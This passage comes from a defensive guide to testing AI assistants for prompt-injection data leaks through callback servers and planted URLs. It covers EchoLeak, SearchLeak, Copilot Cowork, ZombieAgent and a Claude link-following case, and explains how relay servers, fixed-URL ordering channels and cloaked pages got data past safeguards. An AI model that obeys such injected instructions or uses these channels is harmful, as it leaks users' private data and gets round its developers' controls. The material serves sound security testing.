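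Companies that monitor their own outgoing traffic have the opposite problem, because a real leak can look like normal traffic. In EchoLeak, the company's log would show an employee's browser contacting Teams, which happens all day in many offices. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* warns against ignoring traffic to a trusted host if that host fetches URLs for other people. It recommends decoding the parameters of such requests and checking them for outside addresses. This only works if the company's equipment can decrypt the traffic and keeps full URLs. Even then, the company cannot see Microsoft's later request to the attacker.

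A tester controls the callback server and often has access to the employee's browser as well, so the tester can compare the records from both. If the browser's network record contains a request to Teams with the filled planted URL inside it, and the callback server records a request for the same URL from Microsoft a moment later, the URL almost certainly went from the browser through Teams to Microsoft's servers, which then fetched it.

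The tester should also check that a callback can get through. In the forum thread on link previews, a developer called tbull found that the Teams service rejected pictures from a server behind ngrok, a tool that makes a local computer reachable from the internet, but accepted an identical picture from another host. If a callback server behind such a tool receives nothing because of a technical problem, the tester could wrongly conclude that the assistant is safe.

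### Bing fetched the URL in SearchLeak

A year after EchoLeak, the security company Varonis found another Microsoft service that could relay data. The attack in *SearchLeak* (2026) begins when someone clicks a link to Copilot's search page on a genuine Microsoft domain. The link contains a search query, which Copilot treats as instructions. In the demonstration, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox, took the title of an email and put it in the address of an image.

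Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such image code into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived and requested the image immediately. The policy allowed images from Bing, whose search-by-image feature fetches any image URL a user supplies. Bing's servers then requested the attacker's URL, which had the email title in its path.

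Varonis gives `/Your_Security_Code_847291/img.png` as an example entry in the attacker's log. The attack replaced the spaces in the title with underscores, so a search for the exact title would miss it. A canary value with no spaces or punctuation avoids this problem.

The callback matters even more here because the finished answer is misleading. By the time Copilot stops writing, the image code has become plain text, so a tester who reads the answer could conclude that the safeguard worked. If the tester also dismisses the request from Bing as a search engine's visit, very little evidence of the leak remains.

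Bing was already on the list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak evidently did not remove every approved server that would fetch an outside URL.

### Images in messages from Copilot Cowork

In May 2026, Willison publicised an attack involving Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent asks for permission before sending an email or posting in Teams, but it skipped this step for messages to its own user.

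In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user uploads a skill (a file of instructions for the agent) written by someone else. Five of its 81 lines are malicious. When the user asks for a review of the week's work, the agent collects links that let anyone who has them download the user's files. It then sends the user a Teams message containing images from the attacker's site and puts the download links in the image addresses. The attack succeeded in all five trials, which are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

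In the demonstration, the data left when the user opened the message in Teams. PromptArmor says opening such a message in Outlook can also trigger the request. The callback could therefore come hours after the agent's action. If the agent runs as a scheduled task on Sunday night and the user opens Teams on Monday morning, a tester who stops recording when the agent finishes will miss the leak.

PromptArmor does not say which machine contacted the attacker's site. In Teams, it was probably a Microsoft server, because the service that EchoLeak misused normally loads pictures in chat messages. Outlook.com can also load external images through a Microsoft server, as Microsoft's *External image protection in Outlook.com* explains. If the user turns this off, the request should come from the user's own connection.

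An image proxy of this kind changes which machine requests the image, but not necessarily when. According to Windows Central's *How to disable automatic image downloads for email in Outlook*, Outlook on the web downloads images when the user opens an email, even with the proxy on. Outlook on the web and the new Outlook for Windows also load external images by default only for safe senders, according to Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *RM565862* (2026). The attack may therefore need another click there if Outlook doesn't treat the user's own address as safe.

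A request before anyone reads the message is more likely if the message contains a link as well as an image. Safe Links can open links in mail between colleagues before the mail is read. DataDome's *(Bing) MicrosoftPreview* describes a Microsoft preview program that may request a URL when someone types, pastes or receives it. Either request could deliver the data while the message is still unread. PromptArmor reports no early request for the images in its test, and evidence about links is only weak evidence about images.

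A tester can settle this for a particular company with two static URLs. The agent sends its user a message with one URL as an image and the other as a link, and nobody opens the message for a few hours. Any callback in that time shows that a scanner or preview program could leak data without the user opening the message. The tester then opens it to see whether displaying it triggers more callbacks.

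### Fixes and severity ratings

Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak. Fortune (2025) reports that the company tried a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. The final fix was on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

Microsoft published its advisory on SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June, stating that it had already fully mitigated the flaw and that nobody had exploited it.

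| Flaw | Server that contacted the attacker | What the user had to do | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Teams preview service | Ask Copilot a question | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database |
| SearchLeak | Bing image search | Click a link | 6.5 from Microsoft |
| Cowork messages | Probably a Microsoft image service | Give the agent a task and open its message | None in PromptArmor's report |

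The record at GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of software flaws, shows why the two scores for EchoLeak differ. Both are calculated for an attack that needs no action from the user. Microsoft also judged that the attack affects systems beyond the flawed product, which raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and that it lets the attacker alter some data, which raises the score to 9.3.

Microsoft gave SearchLeak its highest severity label, "Critical", even though a score of 6.5 is only medium. The required click is only part of the reason for the lower score, although The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* gives it as the explanation. Adding a required click to Microsoft's scoring of EchoLeak would lower that score from 9.3 to 8.2. The rest of the difference comes from Microsoft's decision that SearchLeak did not affect other systems or let anyone alter data.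 Both attacks used a Microsoft server to send out private data, so the gap between 9.3 and 6.5 exaggerates how much they differ.

PromptArmor attributed the Cowork attack to the product's design and did not report a fix. Its *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* reports a separate flaw, in which a Cowork service for copying files could send data to an attacker, and says Microsoft had mitigated that flaw by 19 August 2026.

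In March 2021, Positive Security reported to Microsoft that the Teams preview service did not filter the URLs it fetched, so an outsider could use it to probe Microsoft's internal network. Microsoft closed the report without a fix. But blocking internal addresses would not have prevented EchoLeak, because the attacker's server was on the public internet, where a preview service has to be able to fetch pages.

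Reddy and Gujral suggest that such a service should fetch only addresses that carry a valid signature from the application. This could stop the service from relaying data, as long as the application does not automatically sign every image address the model writes.

The researchers who found EchoLeak, now at Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they call ReLeak, on 3 December 2026. Like EchoLeak, each starts with an email that the victim doesn't have to open. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the routes for getting data out as an image URL, a link in a saved file and code. Microsoft fixed the attacks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress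 has been made." If a tester repeats the original EchoLeak attack today and gets no callback, that is good evidence that Microsoft closed that route but weak evidence about the others.

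## Search crawlers and ChatGPT's list of public URLs

A search crawler usually requests a planted URL because the URL has appeared on a public web page. The visit is not evidence of a leak, but it can affect later tests of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's agents can open a URL automatically if an independent crawler has already found it on the public web. Otherwise, ChatGPT may refuse to open it or warn the user first. A planted URL that produced no callback last week may therefore produce one today, even if the model hasn't changed.

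### How a crawler finds a planted URL

A crawler cannot read a private mailbox, so it should never visit a planted URL that exists only in one email. The URL can become public in several ways:

- The tester puts it on a public page to see how an assistant handles web content.
- Someone shares a chat that contains it, and a crawler reaches the shared page.
- The tester publishes a report with the URL in an example.
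- An email gateway submits it to a public database such as urlscan.io.
- The tester gets a security certificate for its host name, and the issuer enters the name in a public log.

Browsers expect certificate issuers to record website certificates in public Certificate Transparency logs, which anyone can watch for new host names. If the tester gets a certificate for `k7f3.tester.example`, strangers may soon visit the site. They will probably request the front page or a few common addresses, because the log shows only the host name and not the rest of the address, such as `/offer?ref=`. A wildcard certificate for `*.tester.example` covers this host name without listing it in the log.

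A URL in a published report can attract visitors for as long as the report stays online. Making the URL unclickable may not prevent this, because some crawlers copy addresses from plain text or code, as ByteDance's did in the experiment with the personal website. Replacing the host name with an invented one is safer.

### Bulk crawlers and fetchers that act for a user

Like Google and OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity use separate bots for bulk crawling and for fetching pages on a user's behalf.

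The table draws on the documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and on Cloudflare's *Bot reference* for the roles of Perplexity's bots.

| Company | Bulk crawlers | Fetchers that act for a user | Do the user fetchers obey robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | Not necessarily |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Yes |
| Google | Googlebot and others | Google-Agent, Google-NotebookLM, Google Messages | Generally no |
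| Perplexity | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | Generally no |

The last column matters if a tester uses a robots.txt file to keep crawlers off the callback server. A file that bars every bot also bars Claude-User. If injected text led Claude to request the planted URL through that fetcher, the server would record no visit to that URL. ChatGPT-User might still visit, so the file could make Claude look safer than ChatGPT in a comparison.

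Disallowing the bulk crawlers by name in robots.txt avoids this problem. Anthropic asks site owners to publish the file on every subdomain, so a callback server that gives each planted URL its own host name must serve it on every host name. The log will also include crawlers' requests for the file. OpenAI sometimes adds a "robots.txt" marker to the user agent for these requests, which makes them easier to recognise.

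Advice about ChatGPT from before 9 December 2025 may be out of date. Until then, OpenAI's documentation indicated that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

### Checking who sent a request

Any program can put "GPTBot" in its user agent, so testers need to check the IP address too. OpenAI publishes a separate list of addresses for each of its bots. Anthropic also publishes a list, and Cloudflare's bot directory links to one for Perplexity-User.

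Google also publishes lists, but it recommends two DNS lookups for checking a single request. The tester first looks up the IP address's hostname, which should end in `googlebot.com`, `google.com` or `googleusercontent.com`. The tester then looks up that hostname and checks that it resolves to the same address. The second lookup is necessary because whoever controls an IP address can give it a misleading hostname, but only Google can make a name under `googlebot.com` point to that address.

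A request from a genuine Google address may not come from a Google product. Fetches by websites that Google's customers run on its cloud come from hostnames ending in `gae.googleusercontent.com`. Google's own user-triggered fetchers have hostnames that begin with `google-proxy` and end in `google.com`.

These checks identify the company but not the user. A genuine ChatGPT-User request could come from the assistant under test, from an employee who pasted the link into a personal ChatGPT account, or from a stranger who found the URL in a published report.

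Some AI products may also visit URLs without identifying themselves. In August 2025, Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* alleged that Perplexity reached sites that had blocked both of its declared bots. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, and Perplexity disputed the findings.

Agents that work through an ordinary browser are hard to recognise even when nothing is done to disguise them. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested seven and found that Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. The researchers could identify all seven by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, but a single request to a callback server reveals none of that behaviour.

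### How ChatGPT decides which URLs to open

Rehberger told OpenAI in early 2023 that injected text could make ChatGPT send private data to an attacker in a URL. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI added a first safeguard, `url_safe`, that December, but it was unclear how the system determined which URLs were safe. Rehberger found several ways around it. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes one he reported in October 2024, which sent a user's recent chat history to an address on Microsoft's cloud storage service. Any customer can create an address on that service, so it isn't safe to allow every URL on the domain.

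OpenAI explained its newer approach in January 2026, in its post on link safety and a paper called *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. In the mailbox example, the check would work like this:

1. A crawler records the URLs it finds on public pages. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. Injected text leads ChatGPT to build `https://k7f3.tester.example/offer?ref=4be19c07d2a84f31`, which contains the canary value.
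3. Before loading the page, the system checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact URL.
4. If it has, ChatGPT can load the page automatically. If not, the system tells the agent to try another website or asks the user to approve the link.

The crawler has never encountered the canary value, so its records should not contain this URL. They may well contain the address with nothing after `?ref=`, but that is a different URL, so it does not count as a match.

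OpenAI says only that a public URL is "much less likely" to contain a user's private data. This wording is sensible because private links sometimes become public by accident. If a security product had already published the filled URL on urlscan.io, a crawler could have recorded it, and the check would then let it through.

OpenAI decided against a simple list of trusted websites partly because many reputable sites have redirects, which forward visitors to another address. An attacker could use one to send data through a trusted site to an untrusted one. Requiring the full URL to match one on the list of public URLs prevents this, because the trusted site's URL would have to contain the private data and so would not be on the list. The same check would probably have stopped EchoLeak, which relied on an approved Teams host name.

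OpenAI also argues that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. The exact-URL check still shows some warnings, because many harmless URLs are new or private.

One exception, as Rehberger understands it, is that ChatGPT treats any URL in the user's own message as safe for the rest of the chat. If a tester pastes the malicious email into ChatGPT instead of letting ChatGPT find it in the mailbox, the planted URL may pass the check for this reason alone. The same URL with the canary value added would still be a new URL.

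### Consequences for testing

OpenAI's post does not discuss security tests that use planted URLs. The results in this table are inferences from its rule and from Rehberger's account:

| Planted URL | Expected result in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Static URL that has never been public | Refusal or warning |
| Static URL that the crawler has recorded | ChatGPT can open it automatically |
| Static URL in the user's own message | ChatGPT can probably open it automatically |
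| Template URL filled with the canary value | Refusal or warning |

Suppose a tester plants a new static URL in an email on Monday, and ChatGPT does not open it. On Tuesday, the tester puts the same URL on a public page, where the crawler finds it. On Friday, the tester repeats the original test and receives a callback from ChatGPT-User. The model may have tried to open the URL both times and succeeded only after the crawler had found it, so the callback alone does not show that ChatGPT has become more vulnerable to prompt injection.

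A visit from GPTBot or OAI-SearchBot suggests that the URL's status may have changed but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI does not specify in its post which crawler builds the list or how long a new URL takes to count as public. To test this, the tester can create two static URLs on the same server and publish only one. Some days later, the tester plants both in an email and has ChatGPT process it. If ChatGPT repeatedly opens the published URL but not the other, the likely reason is that it checks URLs against the public list.

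A refused URL also does not show that the model resisted the injected text. The model may have found the canary value and put it in the URL as the attacker wanted, with the check stopping only the final request. The callback server's log would look the same if the model had ignored the attack.

ChatGPT's warning can help here because it displays the URL. If the URL contains the canary value, the model followed the injected text. If the system only directs the agent to try another site, the tester needs a record of the agent's attempted requests, which a commercial product may not provide.

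The check can also prevent the model from reading the malicious instructions. If they are on a new web page that the agent has to find for itself, the system may refuse to load the page. The absence of a callback is then no evidence of how the model would respond to the instructions.

Rahman and Kim ran into a similar problem when they compared ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which developers can use directly through OpenAI's API. Some disguised requests got GPT-4o to leak the secret in every trial. ChatGPT leaked it in none of 48 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.4%. They list several possible reasons, including a different model, a filter in the browsing tool and a stricter system prompt, but don't choose between them. The URL check is an unlikely reason, because they looked for the secret in ChatGPT's reply, not in a web request.

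### Leaking data through a choice of public URLs

The check does not stop the attack that uses 36 ordinary pages, one for each letter and digit, if the crawler has recorded them all. Rehberger says OpenAI acknowledges this gap in its paper. He points out that anyone with a fairly large website probably has enough recorded pages already.

The attacker learns only which page the agent opens. A choice between N pages can convey up to log₂(N) bits, so the attacker can learn more from each request when there are more pages.

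The 16-character canary value contains 64 bits. With 16 pages, each request conveys 4 bits, so the whole value takes 16 requests. With 1,000 pages, each request conveys almost 10 bits, so seven requests would be enough in theory, but the model would have to follow a complicated code without making mistakes.

An AI system could leak the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a mailbox mentions a planned takeover, with a single request for one of two public pages, where one page means yes and the other means no.

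Rehberger suggests storing each page for a few minutes or preventing the agent from opening the same URL twice in one session. If an agent could open each of 16 pages only once, there would be 16!, or about 2.1 × 10¹³, possible orders. The order could then carry about 44 bits, too few for the full canary value. An attacker could get around this limit by using more pages, and the limit would not protect the answer to a yes-or-no question.

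### ZombieAgent

The security company Radware demonstrated this kind of leak against ChatGPT. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that after ShadowLeak, an earlier attack announced in September 2025 (Radware, 2025), OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from changing URLs or adding data to them. ChatGPT could still open a URL exactly as someone had provided it.

ZombieAgent got past this restriction with a set of fixed URLs. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions to someone who had connected ChatGPT to Gmail. When that person asked ChatGPT to do something with their mail, it read the instructions and opened the URLs in an order that revealed private information. As with ShadowLeak, the requests came from OpenAI's servers.

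Radware also showed that instructions in a shared file could enter ChatGPT's memory, which carries information from one chat to the next. ChatGPT then leaked data in later chats too. One test can therefore cause callbacks during another, unless each test uses a new account or starts with an empty memory.

Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles reports of security flaws. Bugcrowd reproduced it four days later, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware's timeline gives a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack but not the number of attempts.

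It is unclear whether the public-URL check was the fix for ZombieAgent, which OpenAI's January post does not mention. Rehberger dates the stronger protections to around August 2025, before Radware's report, but the rule Radware describes is weaker because it would allow a new static URL from an email, which the public-URL check would block. Perhaps the stronger check did not yet cover chats connected to Gmail. Test results from autumn 2025 may therefore not reflect how ChatGPT treats the same email now.

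The public-URL check makes an attack like ZombieAgent harder because the attacker's pages have to be in the crawler's records first. But an attacker can put pages on a public website and wait for the crawler to find them.

### A similar gap in Claude

Anthropic uses a related rule for web_fetch, the tool that Claude uses to open web pages. As Willison (2026) explains, the tool can open a URL only if the user entered that exact URL or Claude's search tool returned it. If Claude follows injected instructions to add private data to a URL, the tool won't open that URL.

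The tool originally made another exception, for links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a website that exploited this exception. Hidden instructions on the site got Claude to follow a series of links, and the links it chose revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it has since removed the exception.

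The site showed its instructions only to visitors with "Claude-User" in their user agent. Someone who opened the page in an ordinary browser to investigate the callbacks would have seen nothing suspicious.

Anthropic's rule affects tests much as OpenAI's does. If a planted URL appears only in an email that Claude reads through a connector, the user has not entered it and a search has not returned it. The tool should refuse to open it, so a missing callback is weak evidence that Claude ignored the email.

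### Features the check may not cover

These safeguards work only where developers have built them in. Rehberger found that OpenAI had left the earlier check out of its macOS and iOS apps, and he warns that developers of new features could overlook the current one. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports a now-patched flaw in ChatGPT's HTML preview that allowed chat data to leak even in Lockdown Mode, which has extra restrictions.

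A test on ChatGPT's website is therefore weak evidence about its phone apps or connectors. A tester can test each of them with a new static URL that has never been public and is not in the user's own message. If ChatGPT opens that URL without a warning, its check against the list of public URLs probably does not cover that feature.

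## Sorting callbacks into noise and leaks

A tester can't sort callbacks by sender alone, because the same program may deliver a harmless request in one run and a stolen secret in the next. The request's contents, its timing and the results of further runs are also evidence. The table compares some of the cases described so far.

| Case | Sender in the log | Timing | Contents | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
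| Safe Links checks an email | Microsoft | Before delivery | URL as written | No |
| Slack previews a static link | Slack's preview bot | On posting | URL as written | No |
| Slack previews a link containing an API key | Slack's preview bot | On posting | URL with the key added | Yes |
| EchoLeak | Probably Microsoft | When the browser displayed Copilot's answer | URL with private data added | Yes |
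| TalkTalk repeats a customer's request | TalkTalk | About 30 seconds after the original | Copy of the original | Only if the original was a leak |
| ZombieAgent | OpenAI | While ChatGPT worked on the user's mail | Fixed URLs in an order that spelled out data | Yes |

### Why the contents come first

Slack's preview bot appears twice in the table with the same timing, and only the request's contents distinguish the leak from the harmless preview. The sender and timing mainly show how a request reached the tester's server and are much weaker evidence of whether it carried private data.

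In terms of probability, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a leak by this ratio:

P(evidence if there was a leak) / P(evidence if there was no leak)

If Slack's bot fetches every link in a channel, its name is equally likely to appear in the log whether or not data leaked. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the name does not change the odds of a leak. By contrast, a random guess has about a 5 × 10⁻²⁰ chance of matching a canary value of 16 hexadecimal characters. Even if only one leak in 100 reached the server with the value intact, the ratio would be more than 10¹⁷. The real ratio is smaller because a tester might paste the filled URL into a browser by mistake, which is far more likely than a lucky guess, but it would still be much larger than any user agent or delay could provide.

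When the attacker has written every URL in advance, as in ZombieAgent, the evidence of a leak is in which URLs are requested and in what order. The contents of a single request are not enough, and the tester needs several runs to interpret the evidence.

### Using the sender and timing

Once the tester has found the canary value in a request, knowing who sent it helps identify what needs fixing. If the request came from a chat preview bot, the company can turn off previews for the agent's messages. If it came from the AI company's servers, the assistant's browsing tool probably opened the URL. A home broadband address suggests that someone clicked a link, or that an app on their device fetched it.

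The user agent and the network are most useful together. For example, a request with the GPTBot user agent almost certainly came from OpenAI if its IP address is on OpenAI's list for that bot.

The requested path can also help sort callbacks. Sullivan once received a request for `/scripts/gateway.php`, which was not in the URL he had planted, and inferred that the application contained that path. In a test of an AI system, a request for `/robots.txt` suggests a crawler. A request for `/favicon.ico`, the small icon on a browser tab, suggests that a browser loaded the page.

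PortSwigger's *External service interaction (DNS)*, a reference page for Burp users, recommends checking whether only one function of a website triggers callbacks or every request does. If every request does, the source may be a firewall, a content delivery network or software that analyses the site's logs. By the same reasoning, if every email to a mailbox triggers callbacks, including emails with no instruction in them, the source is probably an email gateway.

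A request that arrived before the email did cannot have come from the assistant, provided the clocks are accurate. In *Collaborator DNS Interaction Before Request*, a thread on PortSwigger's support forum, Nick (2023) described a lookup logged about six minutes before the scanner sent the request containing the host name. Nick had already checked the time zones and the scanning machine's clock. The remaining explanations were a slow clock on the callback server or a scanner that looked up names in advance, and the thread does not establish which was correct. A tester can measure any clock difference by opening a spare URL at a known time and comparing that time with the one in the log.

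### A procedure for each run

The steps below use the mailbox example, but they also suit tests with web pages or shared documents.

1. Create new planted URLs and a new canary value. Cached results from an earlier run then can't hide a callback, and a late callback from that run is easy to recognise.
2. Put the canary value in a different message from the planted text. If both are in one email, a program that simply copies the email could deliver the value. The value should be plain text, because a gateway might visit it if it were part of a link.
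3. Add a decoy to the planted email: a static URL that no instruction mentions. As in phishing tests, a scanner that opens every link should visit it.
4. Make a control run with the same kinds of URL in the same places but no instruction. These URLs need new identifiers as well, so that the tester can tell the two runs apart.
5. Leave the callback server running for at least a day after each run.
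6. Repeat the test with a different canary value.

The waiting period allows for security services that repeat a request hours later and for users who don't open an agent's message until the next morning. Testers who use Burp should save the project to disk before creating planted URLs. Trail of Bits warns that testers lose access to URLs created in a temporary project when Burp restarts, so they would miss a callback that arrived overnight.

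A single control run is rarely enough. Even 120 control runs without a callback are compatible with a background rate of about 2.5%.

ChatGPT and Claude may refuse to open a URL that has never been public, so the tester may need to publish some URLs in advance, and crawlers will then visit them. The canary value should still be new for each run.

Changing the secret also exposes leaks in which the assistant chooses among fixed URLs. Suppose the planted email links to two pages, `/a` and `/b`. To test whether the assistant's choice reveals that the mailbox mentions a takeover, the tester makes ten runs in random order, five with a message about a takeover in the mailbox and five without it. The assistant opens `/a` in every run with the message and `/b` in every run without it.

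If the choice had nothing to do with the message, the five visits to `/a` could have fallen in any five of the ten runs. Only two of the 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252 possible arrangements separate the runs perfectly, so the chance of a perfect split is 2/252, or about 0.8%. This test is an exception to the rule about new canary values, because the tester has to reuse each version of the secret for several runs.

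For a longer secret, the tester should compare both which pages the assistant opens and the order in which it opens them. Radware used a separate URL for each character in each position, so an attacker could reconstruct the text even if the requests arrived out of order.

### Reading the results

A visit to a static URL is not by itself evidence of a leak. If such visits are just as common in the control runs, the injected instruction probably did not cause them.

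A request for the template URL with its placeholder still unfilled is usually uninformative. But if such requests are much more common when the test includes the injected instruction than when it doesn't, the assistant may be following part of the instruction. It may have opened the URL without finding the canary value, or recognised the value as a secret and left it out. The difference would be some evidence of prompt injection but not of exfiltration.

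An invented value in the gap, such as `test123`, is stronger evidence that a model acted on the instruction, since most scanners don't make up values. Some security tools do insert test values into URLs, so the control run matters here too. The tester should also check that the value really is invented. A name or subject line from the mailbox would be a leak of different data. A canary value from an earlier run may have come from the assistant's memory or from an old message the tester forgot to delete.

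If the gap contains the current canary value, the data has left the mailbox, whichever program delivered it. The tester should check the assistant's messages and activity records to find out how the value got into the URL. An employee could have copied it by hand, though this is unlikely if nobody else knew about the test.

Two requests with the same canary value normally count as one leak, so counting runs instead of requests is simplest. The second request can still matter to the company because it may show that another organisation has received the secret.

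### An example with invented figures

Suppose a tester sends 200 emails to a company mailbox. Each email has its own static URL, template URL and canary value, and the assistant processes them one at a time. The figures in this example are invented.

| What the callback server recorded | Emails | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for the static URL | 180 | 90% |
| Request for the template URL with its gap unfilled | 60 | 30% |
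| Request for the template URL with the canary value | 3 | 1.5% |

If the emails in the lower two rows are also among the 180, the callback rate is 90%, while the observed leak rate is 1.5%. A tester who treats every callback as a leak would then report 180 leaks, 60 times as many as the evidence supports, while one who blames every callback on scanners would report none.

The gateway could account for most of the difference between the 180 and the 60 if it opens only some of the links in each email. The control run can test this. If about 60 of 200 control emails also produce an unfilled template request, we need not assume that the assistant opened those URLs.

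Comparing total callbacks with the control run would not reveal the three leaks. Suppose the callback rate in the control run is also 90%. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.03

Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 3 percentage points. Three leaks could raise the callback rate by at most 1.5 points. Here they didn't raise it, because something had already opened the static URLs in those emails.

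If the runs are independent, 3 leaks in 200 runs give a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.5% to 4.3% for the leak rate. The true rate could also be higher if some leaks never reached the server or arrived in a form the tester did not recognise.

A low rate can still be serious because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.985^100, or about 78%.

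### How long a canary value needs to be

A short canary value can appear in a log by accident, because web requests often contain random-looking identifiers. A log of 10,000 requests of 500 characters each has about 5 million places where a match could begin. If all of this text were random hexadecimal, a canary value of k characters would match by accident about 5,000,000 / 16^k times on average. Real logs contain plenty of ordinary text, so this is probably an overestimate.

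| Length of canary value | Possible values | Expected accidental matches for one value | Expected accidental matches for 200 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 characters | 65,536 | 76 | About 15,000 |
| 8 characters | 4.3 billion | 0.0012 | 0.23 |
| 16 characters | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

With 200 values of eight characters, there is about a 21% chance of at least one accidental match. The tester can avoid most of this risk by searching for each value only in requests for URLs from the same run. With 16-character values, the risk is negligible even without this restriction.

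These figures apply only to random values. Rahman and Kim used `SECRET_12345`, which suited their test because the agent already had the secret. In a mailbox test, a model that never found the secret might invent a value like that.

A canary value with only a few random characters has a similar weakness, especially if the search allows for errors. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, uses a 28-character canary to detect whether a model has seen its data. Only the last six characters look random, and the matching rule tolerates about four wrong characters. A guess that includes the fixed part therefore needs only two of the last six characters to be right, which random hexadecimal guesses would achieve about 5% of the time.

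This matters less for AgentFairBench, because a model that produces the fixed part has probably seen the benchmark. For a leak test, a fully random value is better. With 16 random characters, the same rule would allow two wrong characters, and a random guess would match only about 1.5 times in 10¹⁵.

The identifiers in planted URLs should be long for the same reason. Interactsh, an open-source callback server, uses a 20-character identifier followed by 13 more characters by default, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev. Nobody is likely to guess such an address, so anyone who requests it must have got it from somewhere.

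### Callbacks that contain only a DNS lookup

A DNS lookup can't show whether anything filled a blank in the URL's path or query. According to PortSwigger, some systems look up domain names without trying to connect, which is typically harmless.

Testers can get better evidence from DNS lookups by putting the gap for the canary value in the host name. If the server receives a lookup for `4be19c07d2a84f31.k7f3.tester.example`, the canary value has leaked, even if a firewall then blocks the web request. Similarly, Stuttard considers a lookup enough to confirm an attack that injects code into a website if the lookup could happen only after the injected code had run.

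The source address of a lookup rarely identifies the program that caused it. In *How can I be sure about "External service interaction (DNS)" issue*, Marc (2021) asked whether a lookup that seemed to come from Google was a false positive. PortSwigger's support staff replied that the address did not settle the question because DNS servers forward lookups to one another. They suggested opening a new planted URL in a browser and comparing the source addresses of the resulting lookup and web request.

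The program may even be on the tester's own machine. Chris (2017), in *External service interaction (DNS) false positives*, found that the lookups came from whichever resolver the testing machine used, Google's or the internet provider's. Chris suspected that Burp was looking up each host name to check whether its address was in the range under test.

*Strange DNS calls on the Burp Collaborator* (Mikhail, 2020) describes a case that was harder to explain. Opening a planted URL on one computer produced lookups from Amazon's cloud as well as the expected ones from the internet provider. The Amazon lookups never appeared when Mikhail opened the URL on a different computer. This suggests that something on the first computer caused them, although Mikhail did not identify it.

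Repeating a test helps only if the tester sends the same request. Anil (2021), in *Wrong lookup IP address in External service interaction (DNS)*, tried to reproduce a lookup by hand and received nothing in 30 minutes. But Burp's original request had also included the planted host name in the field of an encrypted connection that names the website. Burp doesn't let users fill in that field by hand, so Anil's request was different. The failure to reproduce the lookup was therefore weak evidence that the original was spurious.

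### One request under two identifiers

A callback server can also record one request as visits to two different URLs. Antoine (2021), in *Collaborator*, describes a case in which a server sent a request to one planted host name with another in the request body. Burp Collaborator reported a request for each, although nothing had contacted the second host.

The behaviour seems connected to a deliberate feature. Trail of Bits explains that Collaborator recognises its identifiers in other parts of a request, such as the user agent. This lets testers use their own domain when a firewall blocks Collaborator's usual one.

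In an AI test, double recording could make a leak look like a scanner's visit. Suppose the injected instruction gets the assistant to send the full text of the planted email to the attacker's server. The text includes the decoy URL, so the log also shows a visit to the decoy. A tester who expects only scanners to open the decoy might dismiss both entries. The tester can avoid this by comparing the full requests. If the two entries have the same sender, time, contents and destination host, they are almost certainly one request.

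### What the testing tools count

Promptfoo, Interactsh and Burp treat callbacks differently, so the same scanner visit could count as a failed test in one and only a log entry in another.

Promptfoo has the strictest rule, which counts any request to the tracking address as a failure. Chhabria describes this rule, and Promptfoo's *Indirect Web Pwn Strategy* confirms it. Promptfoo's *Data Exfiltration Plugin* is less clear, because it mentions captured query parameters in one place and any request to the address in another. Under the strict rule, an agent that opened the URL without filling in the gap would fail the data exfiltration test.

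Promptfoo records the query, body and headers of each request, so the tester can look for the canary value before accepting the result. If the information needed for tracking is missing, Promptfoo uses a language model to grade the agent's reply instead. Its documentation warns that missing tracking is not evidence that the agent is secure.

ProjectDiscovery's *Interactsh Overview* describes Interactsh as a way to collect callbacks for analysis, so the tester has to decide which are noise and which are leaks. ProjectDiscovery also makes Nuclei, a scanner that can turn these callbacks into findings using rules in each check's template. One example rule in ProjectDiscovery's *OOB Testing* accepts any DNS lookup, while another requires a web request that contains text from a particular system file, much like requiring a canary value.

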